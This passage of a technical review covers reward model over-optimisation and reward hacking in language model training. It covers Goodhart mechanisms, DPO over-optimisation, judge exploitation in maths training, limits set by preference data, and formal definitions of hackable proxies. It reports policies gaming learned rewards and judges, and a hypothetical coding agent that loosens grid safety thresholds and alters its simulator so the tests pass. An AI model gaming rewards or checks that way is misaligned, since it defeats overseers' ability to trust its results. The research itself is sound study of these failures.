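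Policy size had surprisingly little effect on how soon training began to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with a nearly identical gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy began with better responses and gained less from training. These results held with both a small reward model and one of 3 billion parameters, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were far less capable than current models.

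### Why the same KL divergence means different things

Reinforcement learning had a much larger KL divergence from the reference policy than best-of-N by the time it reached the same gold score, and by the time over-optimization had lowered that score by the same amount. Best-of-N only picks among responses sampled from the reference policy, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of N. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous policy, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

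Much of a policy's movement away from the reference policy can be irrelevant to quality. Suppose the reference policy starts 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and a trained policy starts every answer that way but is otherwise unchanged. The KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, which is more than best-of-148 sampling produces, yet the answers are no better. A small, well-aimed change can alter quality a lot while adding few nats. A developer can therefore use KL divergence to compare two runs of the same method, but a safe limit found with best-of-N is a poor guide to when to stop reinforcement learning.

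The two methods look more alike when compared at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but later reached a higher gold peak. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found, using human judges, that best-of-N and PPO policies with the same average reward wrote summaries of similar quality, even though the PPO policies were further from the reference policy. The proxy score is also an imperfect common scale, but it measures what both methods optimize.

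In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

### Selecting noise and leaving the training data

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. The two that matter most here predict different curves.

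In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true reward plus some unrelated noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets players who are better than average, but not as good as their height suggests, because ability depends on other things too. Write X for the true reward and Z for independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero, so that the proxy score is X + Z. The expected true reward of a response with proxy score s is

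s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is the covariance of the true reward with the proxy, which equals Var(X) because the noise is independent, divided by the variance of the proxy. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true reward of 2, and one with a score of 6 has 3, so on average half of any gain in the proxy score is noise. But the expected true reward still rises whenever the proxy score does, so under these assumptions selection on noise cannot produce the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

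For quality to fall, its relationship with the learned reward must change as optimisation continues, as in extremal Goodhart. Distribution shift leads the policy to responses where the old pattern no longer holds. If the longer answer was usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. That works until the answers are complete, after which the policy earns reward by padding them. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model was biased towards longer summaries in this way. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the shorter version higher only about two times in three, while human judges preferred it about three times in four.

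Gao and colleagues expect that this mechanism accounts for most of the decline, and so for the β term. They think noise explains the difference between α and the steeper slope of the proxy score. This reading is sensible and fits with β falling as reward models grow and presumably generalise better. It is still an interpretation, because the experiments measured the total gold score, not the contribution of each mechanism.

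The argument against noise also depends on very large errors being rare enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if they are too common, the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, even when the errors are unrelated to the goal. A simple example shows a similar effect. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except that it gives one response in a thousand 10 extra points, regardless of quality, and that true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-100 usually contains no such response, and the winner's average quality is about 2.3. Best-of-1,000 usually contains at least one, which wins because of its bonus, and the average drops to about 1.4. So a fall in the gold score doesn't by itself prove that the policy has moved outside the training data.

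Errors that depend on a recognisable feature are worse than scattered ones, because the policy can learn to produce the feature every time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore splits a judge's score into true reward, systematic bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias instead of the true reward. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy kept apologising until training collapsed.

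The other two mechanisms played a smaller part in Gao and colleagues' account. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. Informative answers tend to be long and good, so a reward model may favour length, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like noise in their results. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. They thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the formulas might fail for stronger models.

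### Training directly on the comparisons

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they over-optimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings of β, here the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

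For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the KL penalty was low, most policies performed best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately. The largest was more resistant to over-optimisation and showed little or none with IPO.

The different loss functions help explain IPO's advantage. Let x be the difference between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO's loss, ln(1 + e^−x), keeps shrinking as x grows. If one response wins every comparison in the data, DPO can always lower the loss by moving the policy further from the reference policy, however strong the penalty for doing so is meant to be. IPO's loss, (x − 1)², is lowest at x = 1 and rises as x grows beyond that.

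Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape they had found for best-of-N, did about as well, so the result is stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than it is for either formula. Using GPT-4 win rates as the true objective adds some uncertainty, since GPT-4 has biases.

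Rafailov and colleagues offer the explanation that a policy can minimise DPO's loss while mostly writing responses nobody has judged, without exploiting a separate reward model. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, and people have compared only these two, with each winning once. DPO's loss depends on the probability of A relative to B. A policy that writes each half the time minimises it, but so does one that writes each once in a billion attempts and otherwise writes C, which nobody has judged. Real comparisons cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so many responses could take the place of C.

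A small network was trained on a single comparison between two sequences in a toy problem, to test whether training really moves probability to sequences outside the data. All three methods moved a substantial amount of probability to such sequences, while the probability of the compared sequences fell. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the KL penalty applies to the responses the policy writes, so it would at least reflect such a shift. DPO's loss, however, is calculated only on the responses in the dataset.

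A length penalty changed which KL divergences gave good results, but the policies still over-optimised, possibly more than without it. Training statistics were little help in detecting this. Among models of the same size, the implied reward's accuracy in predicting the comparisons had no visible relationship with the quality of the policy's summaries.

### Stronger models and other judges

Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and prompts from real chatbot users. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the N at which best-of-N sampling with each proxy gave the highest gold score. The peaks again followed a regular curve, this time as the preference data grew. Reweighting the responses by e^(t × score) gave much the same results as best-of-N. But they didn't train a policy,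 and they left human preferences for later work.

Generative reward models, which write their verdicts as text, can have the same problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with judges that don't reason before answering earned more and more reward from those judges, but their scores from a stronger gold judge eventually fell. Giving the judges rubrics written by the gold judge didn't prevent this. Policies trained with reasoning judges reached very high gold scores. This is encouraging, but the gold judge was also a language model, and a policy that learns to exploit one model's flaws may score well with another model that shares them.

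*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a smaller reward model to imitate an expert model, using either the expert's full written feedback or only its scores. The reward model trained only on scores was much less robust. Policies over-optimised against it within 200 training steps, and did so again after every update to the reward model.

Mathematics is a cleaner test because the true objective is whether the answer is right. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school-level word problems without a KL penalty. The reward came from a language model judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a policy with half a billion parameters after 150 steps. The second column gives the probability that the judge initially scored a random correct solution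 above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Judge's initial accuracy at ranking | Solutions the judge accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The judge's approval rose in every case, but no policy became clearly better at mathematics. The wrong answers were typically fluent solutions with one bad step. The strongest judge accepted one in which a larger policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

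Unlike the curve that Gao and colleagues found, this one shows no clear initial improvement. When Wang used true correctness as the reward, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained about 5 percentage points, so a better reward could have helped it. The half-billion-parameter policy showed no detectable gain even then, so its failure to improve under the judges may be due more to the short training run than to the judges. But the short run can't explain why it collapsed under the weakest judges, because its accuracy held steady under the true reward. Reward models like these judges aren't good enough at any stopping point the experiment could identify.

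Wang also tested the idea that exploitation depends on how capable the policy is compared with its judge. In two comparisons planned in advance, the policy further behind its judge in capability exploited it sooner, the opposite of what the idea predicts. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, better judges were exploited less deeply. This agrees with the weak effect of policy size in Gao and colleagues' experiments. However, 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the capability gap, and only one had a judge smaller than the policy.

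The newer evidence from human judges covers only very light optimisation. Choi and colleagues used summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items, then predicted how much human-judged quality would rise when they gave more weight to high-scoring items among the other 70%. Including B made the predictions more accurate than using A alone. But they tested only up to 0.1 nats, about half the divergence of best-of-2, so we can't tell from their data whether quality falls under stronger optimisation. In a small experiment with real DPO training, scored by a reward model instead of people, the policy achieved about half the gain of the idealised reweighting at the same divergence.

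### What a gold reward model leaves out

When a model supplies both the labels and the final scores, the labels match the objective by definition. Gao and colleagues' experiments therefore measure only the damage from fitting and optimising an imperfect copy of the gold model. They leave out cases where human judgments fail to reflect what the designers want, such as the fake grasp that fooled people in OpenAI's robot experiment. Human labels would add these errors, and the true objective could then peak earlier than the gold score does. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their work.

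The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas people disagree and make mistakes. The proxy and gold models had the same architecture and similar initial training, so they may share errors. If both overrate the same kind of response, the gold score will keep rising as the policy produces more of it. A heavily trained policy can also write text unlike anything in the gold model's training data, and the gold scores for such text no longer reliably match human judgment.

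Lambert describes a design from Anthropic that stays closer to human data. Anthropic split its human comparisons in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. It then trained a policy against one model and scored the policy with both. If the two scores diverge, the policy is exploiting errors peculiar to the model it was trained against. The test can't reveal errors that both models learned from the same group of labellers.

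This matters even on a simple question, such as the riddle in Gao and colleagues' example. Their gold model scored the right answer, a sponge, at 0.48 and the best-of-30,000 answer, a pothole, at 0.55, so the experiment counted the pothole as the better answer.

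## How much improvement a given amount of preference data can support

The number of comparisons available for training limits how much a reward model can improve a policy. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models on datasets of different sizes, all labelled by the gold model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance, and optimising against them did little to raise the gold score. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. Larger proxies improved faster with additional data, but they needed nearly as many comparisons to reach the threshold. The similarity in thresholds may be peculiar to the set-up, since it contradicted other findings inside OpenAI.

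Training a reward model for four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher score. But the coefficients in Gao and colleagues' formulas changed less regularly with the amount of data than with reward model size, so a developer can't use them to predict how much another 10,000 comparisons would improve the score.

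### A ceiling on the gain

Aouad and colleagues used a simplified model to derive a rule for how much improvement preference data can support. The model has a huge collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share p of these responses are candidate answers. Before seeing the prompt, and without knowing any rewards, the developer picks M pairs of responses and then learns which response in each pair is better. The reference policy chooses among the candidate answers without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the comparisons in any way, but its KL divergence from the reference policy must average no more than K nats.

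Its average gain over the reference policy then obeys

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Suppose p = 0.01 and K is large enough not to matter. With 10,000 comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is ln 201, or about 5.3, and the ceiling is 3.3σ. With a million comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is ln 20,001, or about 9.9, and the ceiling is 4.5σ. A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by a little over a third. Raising it by another 1.2σ would take more than 400 million comparisons.

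### Where the two limits come from

The limit from K is the square-root relation described earlier, and its proof rests on a general inequality. For any two distributions P and Q and any quantity f,

average of f under P ≤ KL divergence of P from Q + ln(average of e^f under Q).

Let P describe the trained policy's choices and Q the reference policy's, and let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. Because the reference policy ignores rewards, the reward of its choice follows the original normal distribution, and the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

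gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average no more than 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The most a policy could hope for is to pick the best of the relevant compared responses every time, or to settle for zero gain if they are all below average. Call that ideal gain Z. The value of e^(tZ) can't exceed 1 plus the sum of e^(t × (reward − μ)) over those responses, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

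average of Z ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

which is the earlier expression with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t finishes the proof. The logarithm appears because the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 200 averages about 2.7σ above the mean, and the best of 20,000 only about 4.0σ.

### How close a policy can get

The ceiling is a loose upper bound, because M comparisons usually can't identify the best of 2M responses. If each response appears in only one pair, the developer knows only whether it won or lost. A winner is on average 0.56σ above the mean, and under this model's assumptions that average is the same even with a million pairs.

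To do better, the developer has to use each response in many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. They prove that this comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling as the data and K grow without limit. At practical sizes the shortfall can be larger. A million comparisons are enough to rank 1,414 responses, and with p = 0.01 about 14 of them suit a typical prompt. The best of 14 averages 1.7σ, well under half of the 4.5σ ceiling.

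### What the experiment can distinguish

In their experiment with the 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. At each of ten dataset sizes, they recorded the highest average gold score reached at any amount of optimisation. They fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to these scores, with four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve accounts for. The first three rows are for best-of-N and the last is for reweighting by e^(t × score).

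| Proxy and labels | √ln M | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact labels | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gains clearly grow more slowly than √M, but the evidence for √ln M over plain ln M is much weaker. Statistical tests favoured √ln M for the two larger proxies with exact labels. For the smallest proxy the two fit almost equally well, and with noisy labels ln M fits slightly better. The curves are hard to tell apart over this range. If they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. The choice matters more for forecasting, because between 300,000 and 300 million comparisons the ln M curve predicts about 30%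 more additional gain than the √ln M curve.

Because a and b were free to take any value, the fits test the shape of the growth but not the height of the ceiling. The experiment also departs from the theory in an important way, because each response appeared in only one pair and the test prompts were new. If rewards really were independent, those comparisons would have been useless for judging the new responses. The proxies improved because good responses share features that a neural network can learn. The theory represents this kind of generalisation only crudely, through p. The agreement in shape is useful to know about, but the proof doesn't explain it.

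The curve also assumes that rewards are normally distributed, which is another simplification. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four prompts and found all four skewed towards low scores, so the curve seems to hold despite some departure from normality. Larger departures would change it. If rewards had exponential tails, making very good responses more common than under a normal distribution, the best reward among k responses would grow with ln k instead of √ln k. If an answer can only be right or wrong, the reward stops improving once the policy reliably picks a right one.

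### Random errors in the labels

For the noisy labels, Aouad and colleagues drew each choice from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 choices differed from the exact ones. The noise did little damage, which makes sense because random flips weaken a preference without reversing it, as long as fewer than 50% of labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, for example, a 90% preference becomes a 66% preference. The careless answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for have the same effect.

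If random errors flip a share ε of the labels, each comparison of two closely matched responses gives (1 − 2ε)² as much information about the gap between them. With 30% of labels flipped, a developer needs about six times as many comparisons to get the same information. This loss of information lowers a logarithmic ceiling only modestly. In the earlier example, cutting a million comparisons to a sixth lowers the ceiling by roughly 0.5σ, from 4.5σ to 4.0σ.

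Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. They report that accuracy fell little until 30–40% of labels were flipped, while the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. With 30% flipped, most models kept over 90% of their best accuracy, but one 7-billion-parameter model kept only 79%.

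A reward model's accuracy can also understate the damage from wrong labels. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in Anthropic's chatbot comparisons, a small reward model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. The average gap between its scores for the better and worse responses shrank faster, and fell by half when 16% of the labels were swapped. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the gap fell by half at 33%. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no preference, and using a reward model trained on it to pick the best of 64 responses brought no improvement, as measured by a reward model trained on the clean labels. The corrupted model's own scores still rose with the number of responses it chose from. Its scores weren't random, because they had become more closely tied to response length.

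Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. Wu swapped every label among the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, which reversed the reward model's preference on 40% of pairs, almost as many as were reversed when half of all labels were swapped at random. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed only 23%. The test exaggerates how often unsure judges would be wrong, because a judge who can't tell two responses apart would still be right about half the time. It is closer to what would happen if judges shared a mistaken preference that decided close calls.

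### Relevance and variety

Since the ceiling depends on p × M, 10,000 comparisons with p = 0.14 give the same ceiling as 140,000 with p = 0.01. Shen and colleagues compared real datasets of these sizes and found that 10,000 examples from a safety dataset outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic's more general one on a standard reward model test. For most of the datasets and tasks they tried, adding more of the same data didn't help on this test.

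Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on labelled solutions to mathematics problems and found that, for a given number of examples, having more problems was better than having more solutions to each one. Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset by increasing the number of prompts from two to 1,000, so collecting more comparisons on a fixed set of prompts would probably bring less improvement than their curve predicts. Hou and colleagues also found that policies trained by reinforcement learning gained considerably less than best-of-N selection with the same reward model. Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy, so their curve may overestimate what training would achieve.

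Neither experiment used human preferences, but a much larger one did. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as the preferences. With more data, the models kept getting better at spotting answers with deliberate flaws. The larger ones also improved at recognising correct answers to factual and technical questions. Tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because the models became more neutral about style as they trained, while some of the tests rewarded longer or richer answers. These results measure how well the reward models predict, not how much a policy gains from being trained with them.

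### Choosing pairs along the way

Ranking responses takes many more comparisons when all the pairs are fixed in advance. Suppose the developer in the simplified model can choose each pair after seeing the earlier answers. With a million exact comparisons, a standard sorting algorithm could then rank about 60,000 responses instead of 1,414. About 600 of them would suit a typical prompt, and the best of 600 averages 3.1σ, compared with 1.7σ before.

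Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using a 9-billion-parameter language model. A reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for the human judge, with its choices sampled from the Bradley–Terry model. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt. One hundred small networks attached to the trainable reward model each predicted the winner of every pair, and the program sent the judge the pair on which their predictions varied most. After every 64 prompts, the program updated both the policy and the trainable reward model using the judge's choices.

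With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000 comparisons of the reference policy's responses. Updating during collection helped even when the program picked pairs at random, and picking uncertain pairs helped further. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had found no reliable benefit from a similar selection method.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons collected this way would match a billion collected in the usual way. They extended the curve for the usual method to 5,000 times the size of the largest dataset they tried, so the projection is more a guess than a finding. The simulated judge supplied both the labels and the final scores, as Gao and colleagues' gold model did.

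### How the KL budget should grow

The formula gives a rule for how far to train. If K is well below ln(pM), the comparisons could support more optimisation. If K is well above it, the extra movement away from the reference policy can't bring any more gain. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with ln(pM), so each doubling of the data adds 0.7 nats to K and a hundredfold increase adds 4.6.

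The KL divergence of best-of-N is close to ln N − 1, so N can grow roughly in proportion to M. With p = 0.01, the two limits meet at about N = 545 for 10,000 comparisons and N = 54,000 for a million. A developer can't use these numbers directly, because p is unknown and reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that has already worked on a smaller dataset.

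The theory differs most from Gao and colleagues' results in that going over the budget does no harm. To show that a policy can achieve the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues use the posterior mean as the proxy, which is a response's average true reward given the comparisons. If a policy raises its expected score under this proxy by 1, its expected true reward also rises by 1, so the gain can level off as K grows but can't fall.

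The true reward falls only if the proxy overrates the responses that the policy moves towards. Suppose one response won its only comparison and another won 90 out of 100. With exact labels, the first response's posterior mean is just 0.56σ above average. A plain Bradley–Terry fit with a separate score for each response raises the first one's score without limit, because that response has no losses. Given thousands of barely tested responses, a policy trained hard against such scores would produce those that won by luck more often than those that won consistently over many comparisons. More comparisons help only if they include the responses that the reward model overrates.

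### When a weak reward is worse than none

In Aouad and colleagues' model, optimising a reward that contains no information leaves the policy no worse than before. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar model in which doing so can be disastrous. Its example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. An untrained agent would accomplish nothing, and the grid would run as it does now. A very capable agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so the tests still passed.

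Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain before an agent can safely maximise it without restraint. Their answer is a lower bound:

information ≥ (1/a) × KL(v, u).

Here v is the lowest acceptable average reward, and u is slightly more than what the agent would earn by maximising an arbitrary reward. KL(v, u) is the divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities v and u, and a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. If v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and a is one in a million, the divergence is 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3/a bits, or 2.3 million. One comparison supplies at most one bit, so the developer needs at least 2.3 million comparisons. Roughly, KL(v, u) is the information needed to point to one acceptable outcome, and 1/a is the number of alternatives the developer must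 supply because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

They argue that the real requirement would be prohibitive, perhaps millions or billions of outcomes at terabytes each. This depends heavily on the assumption that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another. They extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with the same reward, but the weakest step is their argument that a whole group would be about as hard to reach as a single outcome. A capable agent could probably bring about some future in which the grid keeps running safely, even if it couldn't bring about any particular one. If a is 0.5 for such a broad group, the bound falls to under five bits. The argument therefore depends on how broadly the reward model generalises, which the theorem doesn't establish.

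Marklund and colleagues' proof covers proxies that equal the average true reward given what the designer has conveyed, much like Aouad and colleagues' posterior mean. Maximising such a proxy can still make things worse, because it scores only outcomes and leaves out the fact that the agent's untrained behaviour does little harm. A KL penalty restores some of that information by keeping the agent close to its untrained behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about the true reward is enough for some proxy to improve on the untrained agent, provided that the penalty is strong enough. They don't show how to find that proxy or the right strength of penalty.

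## When higher learned reward guarantees a better policy

A developer usually has an already trained reward model and a policy whose score under it has risen. Researchers have proved that the higher score means a better policy under several conditions. The strictest condition covers every possible change to the policy, while more usable ones cover only policies that stay close to familiar behaviour.

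### Rewards that never rank two policies in opposite orders

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of rewards hackable if some policy A earns more than some policy B by one reward and less by the other. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward, whatever the training algorithm. An unhackable proxy may still give equal scores to two policies that earn different true rewards.

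One example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan.

The second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. One policy always cleans just the attic, which earns 1 under both rewards. Another cleans either the bedroom and kitchen or the kitchen alone, with equal probability. It averages 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

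The same thing happens with almost any proxy. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same score. Take a policy that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both, and mix them by following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy matches one of these mixtures in true reward and one, possibly different, in proxy reward. If it matches λ = 0.4 in true reward but λ = 0.6 in proxy reward, then the mixture with λ = 0.5 has more true reward and less proxy reward than this policy, so the pair would be hackable. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, which makes the proxy a rescaled copy of the true reward.

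This argument applies only to an agent that tosses its coin once and then sticks with the result. Most agents randomise afresh at each step, but Skalse and colleagues prove that the conclusion holds for them too, even among policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy score. The only unhackable proxies are then those that rank all these policies exactly as the true reward does and those that score them all equally. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, but training a language model adjusts probabilities continuously rather than choosing from a list.

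The researchers say their definition is arguably too strict because it counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, even if training would never find them. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it matters little that its dishwashing reward would not increase if it did. A hackable proxy may also cause no trouble in practice.

Nobody can confirm that a reward model is unhackable without already knowing how the true reward ranks every policy. Finding two policies that people rank in the opposite order to the reward model is enough to show that the model is hackable. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy itself before deployment.

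### Coverage and pessimism

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, seek a weaker guarantee, that a policy learned from a fixed set of comparisons comes close to the best one. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response and that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. Even under these assumptions, a policy that maximises the ordinary fitted reward can fail, however many comparisons the developer collects.

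In a version of the case used in their proof, a chatbot can give a plain answer or a flattering one, and can add an example to either. Flattery lowers the true reward by 1 and an example raises it by 0.1, so the best response is a plain answer with an example. Judges compare flattering answers with and without an example 10,000 times, but they compare a flattering answer with a plain one, both without an example, only once.

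In that single comparison, the judge picks the plain answer with a probability of 73%. The other 27% of the time, the judge picks the flattering answer, and the fitted reward gives flattery a positive weight. The 10,000 other comparisons can't correct this, and neither could a million more like them, because both answers in each pair flatter. A policy that maximises the fitted reward will then flatter every time, and its true reward will be 1.0 below the best available. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss in their version is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons.

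A pessimistic policy instead maximises the lowest reward consistent with the data. If the developer rules out any weight that would have made the observed result less than 5% likely, one win for flattery is consistent with a weight as low as −2.9. The weight for an example can be no lower than about 0.07, because so many comparisons tested it. Relative to the plain answer, the worst-case scores are then 0.07 for adding an example, −2.9 for flattery, and about −2.9 for both. The pessimistic policy therefore picks the plain answer with an example. This is the right choice, and the policy could make it even though nobody had compared that response with anything, because the comparisons covered the feature that matters.

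In general, Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's shortfall from the best policy is, with high probability, at most

constant × √(number of features / number of comparisons) × coverage term.

The coverage term is large if the comparisons rarely varied the features that distinguish the best policy's responses from a chosen baseline. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The same guarantee holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so a pessimistic policy can't perform much worse than a reference policy that the data cover well.

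The choice of baseline can reverse the result. In the chatbot case, suppose the developer measures every answer against the flattering one that has no example. Dropping the flattery is now the uncertain change, so the pessimistic policy keeps the flattery and adds an example. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the baseline, which here would be the flattering answer. Pessimism favours familiar behaviour, so it helps only if some of that behaviour is good.

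If the features are fixed and known, a developer can check coverage for a particular policy by comparing its responses with the pairs that people judged. Coverage of the best policy is harder to check because nobody knows which policy that is. Real reward models also learn their own features, and Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. When they extend the analysis to rewards that aren't weighted sums, part of the error bound no longer shrinks as the data grow. They see the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a rough substitute for pessimism.

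### Correlation under the reference policy

Developers choose a proxy because it seems to track the objective in ordinary behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalise this by defining a proxy as r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r > 0, across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. The proxy may still be very wrong about behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

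One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow. The true objective is short journey times, and the proxy is average speed. The two are clearly correlated when the self-driving cars drive much as people do. But cars trained on the proxy alone learned to block the slip road, which kept the motorway fast while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

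Laidlaw and colleagues call an r-correlated proxy hackable if maximising it yields less true reward than the reference policy earns. A proxy can avoid being hackable much more easily under this definition than under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adopt the newer definition and prove, under their assumptions, that the corrected rewards their method produces aren't hackable.

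To see what the correlation guarantees, rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. For each behaviour, let w be its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The distance between the two policies is the chi-squared divergence, or χ²:

χ² = average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy.

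If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and the trained policy always writes A, then w is 2 for A and 0 for B, so χ² = 1. If the reference policy writes A only 1% of the time and the trained policy still always writes A, then χ² = 99, while the KL divergence is only 4.6 nats.

Now let e be the part of the proxy that the correlation doesn't account for:

e = proxy − r × true reward.

Under the reference policy its mean is 0, and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r × r = 1 − r². Its average under the trained policy equals the average of (w − 1) × e under the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the two average squares, so

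average of e under the trained policy ≤ √(χ² × (1 − r²)).

The left-hand side is also the gain in proxy reward minus r times the gain in true reward. Rearranging gives

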